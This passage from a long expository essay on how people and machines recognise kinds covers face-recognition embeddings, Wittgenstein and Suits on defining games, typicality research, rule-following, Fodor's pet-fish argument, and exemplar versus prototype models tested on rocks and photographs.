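| Search by age, sex and ethnicity (average precision) | 0.28–0.29 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Search by CelebA attributes (average precision) | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Attributes that the drawn face shares with the original | 61–63% | 83% | 87% |
| Right name out of 500 | 0.1% | 63% | 89% |

Average precision is 1 if every face that fits the description comes before every face that doesn't. The search worked almost as well as it did with CLIP's own embeddings, although the face networks' training labels only identified the person in each image.

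The drawn faces had the right sort of hair, beard and expression, but they weren't good likenesses. Rubab and colleagues compared them with the originals using ArcFace. For the best face network in the table, the similarity averaged 0.08, the same as between two strangers, whereas two real photographs of one person averaged 0.49. Rubab and colleagues blame the picture generators, since CLIP's own embeddings reached only 0.11.

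The names came from CLIP, so the method worked only for people who had appeared in CLIP's training data. On LFW, it named 12 per cent of faces correctly if the person had a single photograph in the collection, and 95 per cent if the person had more than 50. It was also less reliable than CLIP at rejecting people whose names weren't on the list. When Rubab and colleagues removed half the names and allowed false alarms for 1 per cent of the people whose names were missing, the best face network accepted and correctly named 26 per cent of the people whose names remained, compared with 56 per cent for CLIP.

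The design of the face network made a large difference. Two networks trained with the same loss on the same photographs got 63 and 25 per cent of the names right. The better one, like CLIP, was a transformer, which relates every patch of a picture to every other patch. The other was a convolutional network, which builds up from small neighbourhoods. This weakens the idea that all face networks share one structure, because how much of an identity a linear map can transfer depends on more than the training data and loss.

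These results also matter for privacy. Embeddings reveal what people look like, and a linear map can make a network's old embeddings largely compatible with the ones it produces after retraining. This weakens earlier researchers' hope that a company could retrain its network to replace stolen embeddings with incompatible new ones.

### Editing an embedding

Todorov and colleagues looked for directions in the embedding that would let an engineer change an attribute as well as detect it. They trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each embedding of 512 numbers as a list of 8,192, only about 32 of which are nonzero. Each number on the list has a direction in the original space, and adding up the directions, each multiplied by its number, approximates the embedding. The cosine between the approximation and the original was 0.77 to 0.83, so the directions leave out a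 good deal.

To find a direction for baldness, Todorov and colleagues used CLIP to pick the 1,024 photographs that best fitted phrases like "hairless head" and the 1,024 that fitted worst. They scored each item on the list by taking the share of the first group in which it was active and subtracting the share of the second. An item active in 70 per cent of the bald faces and 5 per cent of the others would score 0.65. They kept an item only if, of the 10,000 photographs that activated it most strongly, CLIP also classified at least 80 per cent as bald.

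They then moved an embedding *x* along the item's direction *d*, which has length 1:

*x*′ = (*x* + α*d*) / |*x* + α*d*|

The number α sets the size of the step. To measure its effect, Todorov and colleagues turned the edited embedding back into a picture and used CLIP to score the picture for baldness from 0 to 1. With α = 0.4, the score rose by between 0.28 and 0.53, depending on the face network. Larger steps eventually raised it by 0.92, while the edited embedding kept a similarity of 0.91 to the original. StyleCLIP, which edits the picture itself, raised the score by 0.96, but the similarity fell to 0.49. Other attributes were harder to isolate. For "East Asian", the new method raised the score by only 0.53, with a similarity of 0.76. The researchers used CLIP both to help choose the directions and to score the results, though with different phrases for each.

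Editing hardly affected whether the program recognised people. When Todorov and colleagues set α to 1 and tried every direction, the worst one raised the false non-match rate by half a percentage point. They conclude that the edits preserve identity. But an embedding can change a lot and still pass the threshold for a match. A step of length 1 at right angles to an embedding turns it by 45 degrees. If the step is also at right angles to the embedding of the person's other photograph, this multiplies the similarity between the two photographs by 0.71. A typical similarity of 0.71 would fall to 0.5, still far above the 0 that is typical of strangers. A network could therefore use baldness to identify people and still match a bald man to an edited version of himself with hair.

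### What the attributes don't explain

Anyone can compare two embeddings from a network by calculating their cosine and checking whether it is above the threshold. But this rule isn't a surveyable account of recognising a face, because it starts from the embeddings. The hard part is turning a photograph into an embedding. This takes millions of weights, and listing the attributes in an embedding doesn't explain how the weights produce it.

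The attributes can't replace the embedding in the rule either. Two different men may both be bald and bearded and wear glasses, and one woman's attributes may change between photographs because she dyes her hair or stops smiling. Thirty-three yes-or-no attributes would be enough to tell apart everyone alive if each divided people in half independently of the others and never changed. The 40 attributes in CelebA fall far short of that. One could measure how far short by judging pairs of photographs from their attributes alone and counting how often the verdicts matched the network's.

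Heat maps of the important parts of a face can mislead. Many of them stretch a coarse grid of numbers from late in the network over the photograph, assuming that each square reflects the patch beneath it. Zhang and Günther found that this roughly held in a shallower face network. In deeper ones, the squares at the top of the grid drew on the middle of the face, so a heat map could highlight the forehead when the evidence came from the nose.

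The triplet loss comes closer to a general theory. It fits on one line, has no terms for facial features, and applies to any collection of labelled photographs. In the opening section's terms, it belongs to a theory of learning. It specifies what training should achieve for any set of faces, but finding out what a particular network uses to tell Ruth from Clare still requires examining the trained weights.

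## Games, and words that resist definition

All the photographs of Ruth show the same person, so there is a fact about whether a face network has grouped them correctly. Games may have no such feature in common. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued this in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), and "game" has been philosophers' favourite example of an indefinable word ever since.

### Wittgenstein's argument

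Wittgenstein's book described many uses of language, which he called "language-games", but was open to the objection that it hadn't said what makes them all language. He replied that they have no one thing in common that makes us use the same word for all of them, and he used ordinary games to show how this could be.

Wittgenstein said we should look and see whether all games share something, rather than assume that they must. Board games have a lot in common with card games, but some features drop out and others appear, and the same happens when we move on to ball games. He considered several features that games might share. Competition between players won't do, because patience has only one player. A child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it doesn't win or lose. Skill in chess is very different from skill in tennis. Ring-a-ring o' roses is amusing, but it lacks most of the other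 features.

Wittgenstein found a network of overlapping similarities among games, and he called these similarities "family resemblances". Relatives may resemble each other in build, eye colour, gait or temperament, though no single trait runs through the whole family. He compared a concept to a thread, which gets its strength from many overlapping fibres even if no fibre runs its whole length. He thought it was only playing with words to say that games have something in common because each has at least one of these overlapping features.

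Wittgenstein also argued that a concept doesn't need sharp boundaries. He was replying to the logician Gottlob Frege, who had compared a concept to an area and held that an area with vague boundaries isn't an area at all. Wittgenstein said that nobody has drawn a boundary around games, although anyone can draw one for a special purpose, and that the word works well without one. It makes sense to point and tell someone to stand "roughly there". We explain what a game is in much the same way, by describing a few and adding that these and similar things are games.

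Defenders of the Classical Theory say that such examples hint at a definition we know tacitly. Wittgenstein denied this, saying that if someone else drew a sharp boundary around games, he couldn't acknowledge it as the one he had always had in mind, because he'd had none. He thought that the examples and comparisons we can give express our knowledge completely. People can know how a clarinet sounds without being able to say it, though it would be surprising if someone knew the height of Mont Blanc and couldn't say it.

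Wittgenstein's claim that games have no common feature rests on a handful of candidates, so it can't rule out one that he didn't try. Looking may not reveal a common feature, either. Maurice Mandelbaum pointed out in 1965 that members of a family do share something, their ancestry, which nobody can see in their faces. Strangers can look alike without being related. Resemblance is also too easy to find. A war has opponents, winners, losers and skill, so it resembles chess more closely than ring-a-ring o' roses does, but it isn't a game. McGinn, in *Family Resemblance*, complains that Wittgenstein introduced the idea casually and hardly explained it.

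The claim about boundaries has better evidence. *Natural categories* (1978) reports an experiment in which 30 students judged 540 pairs, such as "apple" and "fruit", in two separate sessions. They agreed that chairs are furniture and cucumbers aren't, but they disagreed about items in between, such as bookends, and often changed their own answers from one session to the next. Carelessness may explain some of the changes. Ignorance is less likely to, at least for bookends, because it's hard to think of a fact about them that would settle whether they're furniture.

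### Suits's definition

Bernard Suits, a philosopher at the University of Waterloo in Canada, thought he had found what games have in common. His best-known statement of it is in *The Grasshopper* (1978), but he had already given almost the same wording five years earlier. Suits (1973), in *The Elements of Sport*, lists four elements of playing a game, and names them after the Latin word for game, *ludus*:

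- The *prelusory goal* is a state of affairs that someone can describe without mentioning the game, such as a ball being in a hole.
- The *lusory means* are the ways of reaching the goal that the rules permit, such as hitting the ball with a club.
- The *constitutive rules* forbid more efficient means, such as carrying the ball to the hole.
- The *lusory attitude* is the player's acceptance of these rules just because they make the activity possible.

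In short, he says, playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

An example in Suits (1967), *What Is a Game?*, shows why he needs the last element. Suits imagines that he could easily shoot a murderer who is about to kill a sleeping colleague. If he tries to save his colleague without shooting because he believes killing is wrong, he is limiting his means, as a golfer does, but he isn't playing a game. If he has no objection to killing and rules out shooting only so that he can attempt the rescue without it, he is playing one, although a bystander would see him do the same thing in both cases.

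Patience fits the definition easily, even though the player needs no opponent. She wants to put the cards in order, suit by suit. The quickest way would be to spread the pack out face up and sort it, but the rules forbid this. She accepts the rules because there would be no game without them.

Chess is harder for Suits's definition to cover, because it's difficult to describe checkmate without mentioning chess. Suits replied that a chess player's goal is a position in which the opponent's king is immobilised. A player could reach that position by moving a knight along a diagonal, so the rules do forbid some possible means. But the king is immobilised only according to the rules of chess. The definition can cover chess if the goal may refer to some of the rules, but then the goal isn't independent of the game, and Suits said it should be.

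In ring-a-ring o' roses, children hold hands, circle round singing, and fall down. They end up on the ground, but they aren't trying to get there by a difficult route. Suits's definition therefore excludes it, and he accepted this, calling such activities "pastimes and not games at all" (quoted by Eichberg in *Do we need a definition of games?*). The game scholar Jesper Juul also held that a definition needn't include ring-a-ring o' roses, though he later thought it was more of a game than he had supposed.

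### Refuting Wittgenstein or changing the subject

Suits accused Wittgenstein of deciding in advance that games were indefinable, and the philosopher Thomas Hurka thinks Suits refuted Wittgenstein. *A critique of Suits’s (alleged) counterexample to Wittgenstein’s position on the definability* replies that Suits found nothing common to all games. Dictionaries call ring-a-ring o' roses a "singing game". Catch is a game too, but it hardly seems to have rules. If a child keeps the ball, a parent will say "throw it back" without mentioning a rule.

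The definition may also exclude people who are plainly playing. In the television series *Squid Game*, people in debt have to play children's games, and guards shoot the losers. Reiland, in *Squid Games and the Lusory Attitude*, argues that they are playing, though they accept the rules only to stay alive. He suggests changing the definition so that it's enough for somebody to impose the rules in order to make the game possible. On this version a closed-book exam is still a game, because the examiner forbids efficient means, such as looking up the answers. Reiland accepts that, as did Suits when Hurka asked him about exams, though most people who have sat one would probably disagree.

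Suits found something that golf, chess, patience and racing share, which Wittgenstein had not considered. That weakens the argument from looking, because a short search can miss a common feature. But Suits was partly defining a different concept. His definition is narrower than the everyday concept of a game, and Wittgenstein had anticipated this when he said that a concept with a sharp boundary would be akin to his own, but not the same. Wittgenstein was also writing in German, and Eichberg points out that the German word *Spiel* covers play as well as games.

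Even a perfect definition like Suits's would explain little about how people recognise games. It depends partly on why the players accept the rules, but someone who passes two people at a chessboard knows at once that they're playing, without knowing their reasons.

### Counting shared attributes

Psychologists used Wittgenstein's idea to predict something they could measure. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, proposed that the most typical members of a category share the most attributes with its other members and the fewest with other categories. They had people list the attributes of items whose typicality had already been rated. An attribute counts for more if people list it for more items in the category. An item's score is the sum over its attributes:

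score = *n*₁ + *n*₂ + … + *n*ₖ

where *n*₁ is the number of items in the category that have its first attribute, and so on.

Here is an invented example with five games. The number after each attribute is its *n*.

| Game | Other players (4) | Skill (4) | Opponents (3) | Table (3) | Luck (2) | Moving about (2) | Singing (1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | – | – | 16 |
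| Chess | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | – | – | – | 14 |
| Tennis | 4 | 4 | 3 | – | – | 2 | – | 13 |
| Patience | – | 4 | – | 3 | 2 | – | – | 9 |
| Ring-a-ring o' roses | 4 | – | – | – | – | 2 | 1 | 7 |

No attribute belongs to all five games, but some games are still more central than others. The theory predicts that people will rate poker as a more typical game than ring-a-ring o' roses. Rosch and Mervis found high positive correlations between such scores and people's typicality ratings for the categories they studied.

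Typicality also predicts how people categorise things. Margolis and Laurence explain that people are quicker to agree that a robin is a bird than that a chicken is, and make fewer mistakes about typical members. When asked to name birds, they mention the typical ones first. *Nature of Categories*, a textbook chapter, points out that familiarity alone doesn't explain typicality, since we see rugs as often as tables, yet consider tables much more typical furniture.

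These results count heavily against the idea that people recognise a bird by checking a definition, since a definition that fits robins and chickens equally doesn't explain the difference in speed. But they don't prove that the category lacks a definition. In 1983 Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found that people rated 3 a better example of an odd number than 447, although they knew exactly what makes a number odd. Similarly, a chicken is a less typical bird than a robin but is still fully a bird. Shared attributes predict which items people find typical or easy to recognise, but someone still has to decide how high an item must score on those attributes to belong to the category.

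### Why definitions fail

Definitions work where someone has the authority to impose them. Hampton (2024), in *Varieties of Natural Concepts*, recalls serving on a London jury in a case of receiving stolen goods. The judge told the jurors that they could convict if the accused had possessed the property, it had already been stolen, and the accused knew this. Astronomers voted in 2006 to redefine "planet", and Pluto no longer counted as one. Wittgenstein said that anyone could draw boundaries of this kind for a special purpose.

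Philosophers who analyse concepts attempt the harder task of finding a definition that matches how people already use a word. In 2015 the American philosopher Michael Huemer tried to explain why they almost always fail. He blames a view he traces to John Locke, that we build most of our concepts out of simpler ones and can discover the parts by introspection. Huemer thinks we learn most words by hearing other people use them, and that understanding a word largely means being disposed to apply it in some cases and not in others. We can't observe these dispositions directly, so we have to imagine a case and see what we want to say about it.

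If he is right, a short definition of "know" might come close, but an exact match would be a coincidence. Many people's habits have shaped which cases "know" applies to, and different habits have shaped "justified", "true" and "belief". Defining "know" by the other three words is like trying to reproduce the outline of France by overlapping the outlines of three other countries.

The account also explains why people reject definitions so confidently. When they hear about the man who watches last year's Wimbledon final, most people see at once that he doesn't know who won this year. They judge the example using the same ability that the definition was meant to capture. So the failure of philosophical definitions is some evidence that people recognise instances consistently without a definition. Their judgements may still follow a pattern that takes a long description, as the outline of France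 does.

Huemer's theory fits words like "game" and "know" better than words for things that science investigates. Margolis and Laurence note that people had the concept of gold before anyone had heard of atomic numbers. A definition based on how those people used the word would have left out what makes something gold.

### Rules for applying rules

Hampton's jurors had a definition, but they still had to decide whether this defendant *knew* the goods were stolen. Immanuel Kant described the general problem in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). He called the ability to tell whether a case falls under a rule the "power of judgement", and argued that logic can't provide rules for it because applying those rules would also take judgement. A doctor may know many excellent rules and still misapply them. Kant thought that people could improve their judgement through examples and practice, but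 couldn't learn it as a set of rules.

Suppose Ana starts using the foreman's card about dull rims. She asks what counts as dull, and he gives her a second card: a rim is dull if the lamp's reflection in it looks blurred. She asks what counts as blurred. If she needed a card for every judgement, she would need infinitely many before she could sort one button. She does sort buttons, so at some point she must recognise a blurred reflection without using a card.

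Wittgenstein began the *Investigations* with a similar case. As Hauptli (2014) recounts in *Hauptli’s Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein’s Philosophical Investigations*, a customer hands a shopkeeper a slip marked "five red apples", and Wittgenstein asks how the shopkeeper knows to look up the colour. He answers that explanations come to an end somewhere. Later in the book, a pupil has learned to add 2 repeatedly, and does so correctly up to 1000. He then writes 1004 and 1008, and insists that he is going on in the same way. The teacher could give him another rule, but he could misunderstand that one as well. Wittgenstein concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule that isn't a matter of interpreting it. (John McDowell later used these passages to argue about moral judgement.)

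The regress shows that every kind of recognition, even of things with good definitions, must at some point happen without guidance from stated rules. But unguided recognition may still follow a pattern that someone else could describe. An equation describes how a monkey's face cell responds, although the cell doesn't use the equation. The convexity rule likewise predicted the chick sexers' judgements fairly well, whether or not they were using it.

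The pupil's mistake does raise a difficulty for anyone looking for such a pattern. Everything he wrote up to 1000 fits "add 2", but it also fits "add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that". Likewise, the network that copied Ana's answers might give completely different answers from hers when the factory changes to a new colour. Testing it on more buttons, or finding out how Ana's visual system works, would rule out some of the possible patterns, but no finite record of her answers could rule out all of them. That limits how sure anyone can be that they have found the right pattern, but it doesn't show that there isn't one.

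### Pet fish

If people apply "red" or "fish" without consulting a definition, perhaps having the concept consists in being able to recognise instances of it. Philosophers call a concept recognitional if having it requires being able to recognise at least some of the things it applies to. Jerry Fodor argued in 1998 that no concept is recognitional, not even RED.

Fodor's argument starts from the fact that people can understand endless new combinations of concepts. Anyone who has the concepts PET and FISH, and knows how to combine them, also has PET FISH. So whatever makes up a concept must combine in the same way. Nobody can recognise every fish in all conditions, so a recognitional theory can require only that people recognise good examples in good conditions. But this ability doesn't combine. A person may recognise dogs and cats as pets, and trout as fish, without being able to recognise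 a good example of a pet fish, such as a goldfish. He concluded that such abilities can't be part of what makes up a concept.

He made the same objection to the theory that concepts are prototypes, or summaries of a category's typical members. As Margolis and Laurence put it, the prototype of a pet is something like a dog or cat and that of a fish is something like a trout, so it's hard to see how anyone could work out from them that a typical pet fish is small and colourful.

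The day-old chicks are a real case of this. Most people can recognise a cockerel as male and a fluffy yellow bird as a chick. They understand what a male chick is, but they can't recognise one.

The main reply is that Fodor asks too much of combined concepts. François Recanati accused him of a fallacy in 2002, arguing that a requirement for having a simple concept needn't have a counterpart for the complex one. Having FISH might require being able to recognise good examples of fish, and having PET might require the same for pets. Someone who meets both requirements and knows how to combine the two concepts would then have PET FISH, even if she couldn't pick out a goldfish. The fact that people understand new combinations doesn't imply that she must also be able to recognise pet fish.

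The reply seems right about the argument from combination, but it doesn't establish that any concept is recognitional. The chick case doesn't establish this either, since people who can't pick out a male chick can recognise males and chicks separately. It does show that people can know exactly what they are looking for and still need years of practice to recognise it.

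## Predicting how people sort rocks and photographs

Much of what chick sexers gain from practice may be memories of birds they have seen. Psychologists have turned this idea into a formula that predicts how often people will put an item into each of several categories. The formula doesn't refer to birds or any other particular subject, so it is psychology's best candidate for a general theory of how people recognise kinds.

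The formula grew out of a dispute over what people remember. As Hampton recounts, Posner and Keele (1968) made up two random patterns of nine dots and taught people to sort other patterns by which of the two each resembled more. Afterwards, people easily sorted the two originals, which they had never seen. They seemed to have averaged the patterns they had seen into a prototype for each category. Ten years later, Medin and Schaffer proposed that people store individual examples, or exemplars, and compare new items with those. Their proposal also explains the dot result, because an original pattern resembles many of the stored ones.

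### From distance to probability

Robert Nosofsky developed the exemplar idea into the generalized context model in 1986. Like Valentine's theory of faces, it treats every item as a point in a space. The distance between a new item *i* and a remembered example *j* is

*d*ᵢⱼ = √(*w*₁(*x*ᵢ₁ − *x*ⱼ₁)² + *w*₂(*x*ᵢ₂ − *x*ⱼ₂)² + …)

where *x*ᵢ₁ is the new item's position on the first dimension and *w*₁ is the attention the person gives to that dimension. A larger weight stretches the space in that direction, so differences there count for more.

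Similarity falls off exponentially with distance:

*s*ᵢⱼ = e^(−*c* *d*ᵢⱼ)

The number *c* sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. If *c* is 1, each extra unit of distance multiplies the similarity by about 0.37, so close neighbours count for far more than distant ones.

The model then adds up the new item's similarities to all the remembered examples of each category. If the totals are *S*_A, *S*_B and so on, the probability that the person answers "A" is

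*P*(A) = *S*_A^γ / (*S*_A^γ + *S*_B^γ + …)

When γ is 1, people choose each category in proportion to its total. The larger γ is, the more consistently they choose the category with the largest total.

The prototype rule is the same, except that it averages the positions of a category's examples into a single point and uses the new item's similarity to that point instead of its total similarity to the examples.

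Suppose a learner has seen two rocks of type A and two of type B. The space has two dimensions, lightness and grain size, and a new rock lies at (9, 5). The weights are all 1, as are *c* and γ.

| Point | Position | Distance from the new rock | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One A rock | (8, 5) | 1 | 0.3679 |
| The other A rock | (0, 5) | 9 | 0.0001 |
| One B rock | (6, 9) | 5 | 0.0067 |
| The other B rock | (6, 1) | 5 | 0.0067 |
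| Average of A | (4, 5) | 5 | 0.0067 |
| Average of B | (6, 5) | 3 | 0.0498 |

The exemplar rule gives A a total of 0.3680 and B a total of 0.0135, so it predicts that the learner will answer "A" with a probability of 0.3680 / 0.3815, or 96 per cent. The prototype rule gives a probability of 0.0067 / 0.0565, or 12 per cent. The predictions differ because the new rock closely resembles one A rock, but A's two rocks are so different that their average resembles neither of them.

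Attention can change the prediction. A learner who ignored grain size would give it a weight of 0. Both B rocks would then be 3 units away instead of 5, and the exemplar rule's probability for "A" would drop to 79 per cent.

The two rules usually agree about categories whose members cluster around a central point, so psychologists designed artificial categories for which the rules make different predictions. In *Concepts and Categorization*, Goldstone, Kersten and Carvalho describe one set of nine items, each defined by four yes-or-no features, that appeared in at least 30 studies, including as rocket ships and faces. Exemplar models mostly predicted people's responses to these artificial categories better, but nobody knew whether people categorise real things in the same way.

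### Ten types of igneous rock

Rocks are real things that most people know little about, so an experimenter can control which examples they learn from. Before testing any rule, Nosofsky's group needed to know where each rock lies in the space. They had 360 photographs, 12 for each of 30 types of rock. *Similarity ratings for basic-level categories from the Nosofsky et al. (2018) database* reports that volunteers rated the similarity of many of the 64,620 possible pairs.

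The group then used a statistical method called multidimensional scaling to arrange the photographs so that the distances between them matched the similarity ratings as closely as possible. The group interpreted the eight resulting dimensions as lightness, grain size, roughness, shininess, how organised the texture looked, strength of colour, redness or greenness, and shape. These dimensions accounted well for the ratings, but people learning the types also used subtler features. The group therefore had other volunteers rate the photographs on five more features, including whether the rock had holes and whether it broke in smooth curves like glass.

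In *Contrasting Exemplar and Prototype Models in a Natural-Science Category Domain*, Nosofsky, Meagher and Kumar (2020) used this space to compare the two rules. They taught 67 people ten types of igneous rock, such as granite, obsidian and pumice, from nine photographs of each type. Everyone went through the 90 photographs six times and heard the right answer after each guess. They took a test immediately afterwards, and 58 came back for another a week later.

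The researchers chose these conditions to give the prototype rule a good chance. Earlier work had suggested that people form prototypes when they see many examples, and that a prototype lasts in memory after the individual examples have faded.

Both tests included the 90 old photographs, 30 new ones of the same ten types, and 30 edited copies of old ones. In the edited copies, the group had turned the rock, trimmed its outline and made it slightly lighter or darker. People did best on the old photographs, less well on the edited copies, and worst on the new photographs. All three sets were about equally far from the prototypes, so the prototype rule predicts equal accuracy on all three.

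A defender of prototypes could say that people also learn some photographs by rote. That explains why they did best on the old ones, but not why they did better on the edited copies than on other new photographs, because rote memory in this version applies only to the very photograph someone has learned. If people compare new rocks with remembered ones, a copy should remind them of its original. (Two types, basalt and diorite, didn't show the advantage for copies. The copies of these rocks seem by chance to have been hard to classify, which both rules partly predicted.)

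To compare the rules on every photograph at once, Nosofsky and colleagues used the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = −2 ln *L* + *P* ln *N*

*L* is the probability of people's actual answers according to the rule, *P* is the number of values the researchers adjusted to fit the rule, and *N* is the number of observations. A lower score is better, and each adjusted value adds a penalty.

| Rule | Adjustable numbers | BIC, immediate test | BIC, a week later |
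|---|---|---|---|
| Exemplar | 7 | 39,952 | 46,921 |
| Prototype | 6 | 45,304 | 49,461 |
| Prototype plus rote memory | 7 | 41,090 | 47,350 |

The exemplar rule ranked first on BIC both times. Its lead over the plain prototype rule halved within a week, which fits the idea that memories of single rocks fade, though people may also just have been guessing more. BIC ranks the rules but doesn't measure how well the best one predicts what people do. The exemplar rule consistently underestimated people's accuracy on the ordinary new photographs, as did a version that used both exemplars and prototypes.

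Nosofsky and colleagues suspect that the space still lacks some dimensions people use. They may be right, since they had already found five missing ones. But anyone can explain a wrong prediction by saying a dimension is missing, so the suggestion means little until someone finds the dimension and the predictions improve.

The exemplar idea also helps explain how people recognise an individual. In *Retention of Exemplar-Specific Information in Learning of Real-World High-Dimensional Categories*, Nosofsky and Meagher had people learn some rock types, then asked which photographs they had seen before. The exemplar model again did better. A prototype can't store the details that distinguish one rock from another, because averaging removes them.

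Remembered examples should matter most when a category's members don't cluster around an average. Geologists class rocks as igneous, metamorphic or sedimentary by how they formed, not by how they look, so glassy black obsidian and coarse, speckled granite are both igneous. *On Learning Natural-Science Categories That Violate the Family-Resemblance Principle* (2017) describes an experiment on learning such broad classes. People did better learning a class directly if its members were similar, but did better learning its subtypes at the same time if its members varied widely.

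### Half a million judgements of photographs

Comparing the rules on familiar things gave a different result. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images by combining deep networks*, collected 511,400 judgements of 10,000 photographs from 2,570 people online. The photographs showed aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and lorries, and participants clicked on one of these ten labels. The originals were 32 pixels wide, so some were hard to make out even when enlarged.

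About 50 people judged each photograph. They were right 95 per cent of the time on average, and they all gave the same answer for a third of the photographs. The rules had to predict the proportion of people who would give each answer, so if 30 people saw a bird and 20 an aeroplane, a rule that gave "bird" a probability of 100 per cent would score badly.

Ten thousand photographs make almost 50 million pairs, far too many for people to rate, so Battleday and colleagues used five ready-made spaces. One was the raw colours of the pixels, one was a hand-designed description of edges, and one came from a network trained without labels. The other two were embeddings from AlexNet and a newer network, DenseNet, both trained on 50,000 other photographs with the same ten labels.

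The choice of space mattered much more than the choice of rule. Both rules predicted people's answers well in the two spaces from networks trained with labels, and poorly in the other three. Within each space, the exemplar rule did about as well as the better versions of the prototype rule, which could adjust how much each dimension counted. When Battleday and colleagues tried to predict the second most popular answer for each photograph, the best prototype version was right 2 percentage points more often than the exemplar rule and 3 points more often than the network's own scores. In an earlier version of the paper, *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale by combining deep networks*, Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) claimed that prototypes outperformed exemplars, but in the published version they claim only that the two are comparable.

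The two rules may have performed about equally partly because the spaces suited prototypes. AlexNet and DenseNet learned to arrange photographs so that flat boundaries separate the categories, and a simple prototype rule produces the same kind of boundary. Battleday and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that the rules also performed about equally in the spaces made from raw pixels and edges. That is weak evidence, because neither rule predicted people well in those spaces.

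Their simulations are more persuasive. They invented categories with complicated shapes and varied the number of dimensions. With few dimensions and many examples, the exemplar rule was more accurate, as in most laboratory studies. With many dimensions and many examples, the two rules did equally well, because a space with more dimensions has many more ways to separate categories with a simple boundary.

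In response to the 2019 version, Nosofsky and colleagues objected that the successful prototype rules had about ten times as many adjustable parameters for measuring distance as the exemplar rule. DenseNet's embeddings have 456 dimensions, so a prototype rule with separate weights for each of the ten categories has 4,560 weights. Battleday and colleagues also reported scores that penalise extra parameters, and the results hardly changed.

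A harder objection to answer is that people learn what cats look like over a lifetime, and nobody knows which cats they remember. The researchers had to use other photographs from the collection as stand-ins for those memories. With the wrong exemplars, an exemplar rule might predict less well than it would with people's actual memories. The rock experiment is therefore the better test of what people store, and its results favour exemplars. Given a suitable space, the formula worked with either rule on the photographs, which are a better test of whether it works outside the laboratory.

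### Where the space comes from

The formula is the same for rocks and photographs, but it can't predict anything until someone supplies each item's coordinates in the space. For the rocks, that meant 13 coordinates for each of 150 photographs, or 1,950 numbers, compared with seven adjustable numbers in the exemplar rule. Human volunteers supplied the coordinates by looking at the rocks. The formula predicts what people call a rock from what they see in it, but it doesn't explain how they see that one rock is shiny and another is full of holes.

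The ten categories of photographs depend even more on the space, because most of the recognition in this study took place inside networks that nobody has explained. The networks had been trained on 50,000 photographs with the same ten labels, so they had already separated cats from lorries before either rule measured a distance. On the roughly 8,800 photographs that people mostly agreed about, the networks' scores predicted people's answers about as well as the rules did. The rules helped most with the other 1,200, where people were less sure.

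The rock study isn't circular, because the volunteers who rated similarity were not judging whether something was granite, and dimensions such as lightness and grain size can describe a rock without mentioning its type. A few such dimensions predicted a good deal about how people sort ten types of rock. That counts against the idea that these types are shapeless, at least as beginners see them. The extra dimensions, which the researchers added because they helped to distinguish the types, are less clear evidence.

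For familiar things, similarity may depend on the categories it is supposed to explain. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models* (Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and colleagues, 2017) compared ways of predicting how similar people find pictures of objects. Networks predicted these judgements better than lists of the objects' features did, but no better than the objects' categories did. Barsalou found in 1982 that people rated pairs of things as more similar after hearing the name of a category that covered both, such as "things that can float". If people find two animals similar partly because they have recognised both as dogs, that similarity can't fully explain how people recognised the animals as dogs.

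The formula may also not cover every way of generalising from examples. The context model predicts that people tend to apply a category more widely after seeing more examples of it, because a new item then has more examples near it. A rival theory by Tenenbaum and Griffiths predicts the opposite, because if ten examples all fall within a small region, the category probably doesn't extend far beyond it, or some of them would have fallen outside. *Is Generalization General?* discusses experiments by Hendrickson and colleagues that found both effects with matched materials. Hendrickson's group concluded that generalising from examples of one category is a fundamentally different problem from generalising from examples of two.

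### Raccoons, zebras and barber's poles

People do not always classify things by how they look. Goldstone and colleagues describe a set of experiments in which people heard about an animal that looked exactly like a raccoon but had a skunk's internal organs, skunk parents and skunk young. The participants often classified it as a skunk.

Such results support the theory view of concepts, often called the "theory theory". On this view, a concept stores knowledge that explains why a category's members have the properties they do (Bloch-Mullins 2018, *Bridging the Gap between Similarity and Causality*). Someone who knows that animals inherit their nature from their parents can conclude that the animal is a skunk, no matter how closely it resembles the raccoons she remembers.

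An exemplar theorist could add parentage as another dimension and give it a large weight. But the explanation would then depend on that weight, and the formula doesn't specify why parentage should count for more than a striped tail. The philosopher Edouard Machery calls this the selection problem. Medin noted that a zebra would be more like a barber's pole than a horse if stripes had enough weight. He and Murphy also pointed out that a plum and a lawnmower share endless properties, such as weighing less than 10,000 kilograms and having poor hearing.

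The context model's partial answer is that people learn to attend to whatever separates the categories. The rock learners were told the right answer 540 times, so they had plenty of chances to find out which dimensions helped. But nobody learns about skunks that look like raccoons through repeated feedback.

Counting every feature equally doesn't solve the problem either. Bloch-Mullins recalls that early numerical taxonomists tried to classify organisms this way, without using any theory. They found endless ways to divide an organism into features, and no reason to prefer one over another. She cites experiments by Ahn and colleagues in which people gave more weight to features that cause an object's other features. Knowledge of causes could therefore help to choose the dimensions for measuring similarity.

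### One theory of concepts or several

Machery thinks psychologists should drop the notion of a concept and study prototypes, exemplars and theories separately. Prototypes hold statistics about a category, exemplars hold facts about individual members, and theories hold explanations. Each accounts for some of what people do, but in his view they are different kinds of thing, and no single theory could explain how people acquire and use all three.

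Some evidence suggests that people learn categories through different processes. Hampton describes a study in which some people learned categories by testing hypotheses about a rule, others memorised examples, and the rest learned nothing. One formula could fit the average answers of such a group without describing what anyone in it was doing. Hampton also cites a review by Ashby and Maddox, which found that learning by rules and learning from examples involve different brain regions.

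Weiskopf, a pluralist, agrees with Machery that there are several kinds of concept but sees no need to abandon the general notion. "Painkiller" is a useful word even though painkillers work in different ways, and "concept" might likewise refer to whatever lets people sort things and reason about them. Pluralists can keep the word, but like Machery they give up on a single theory of concepts.

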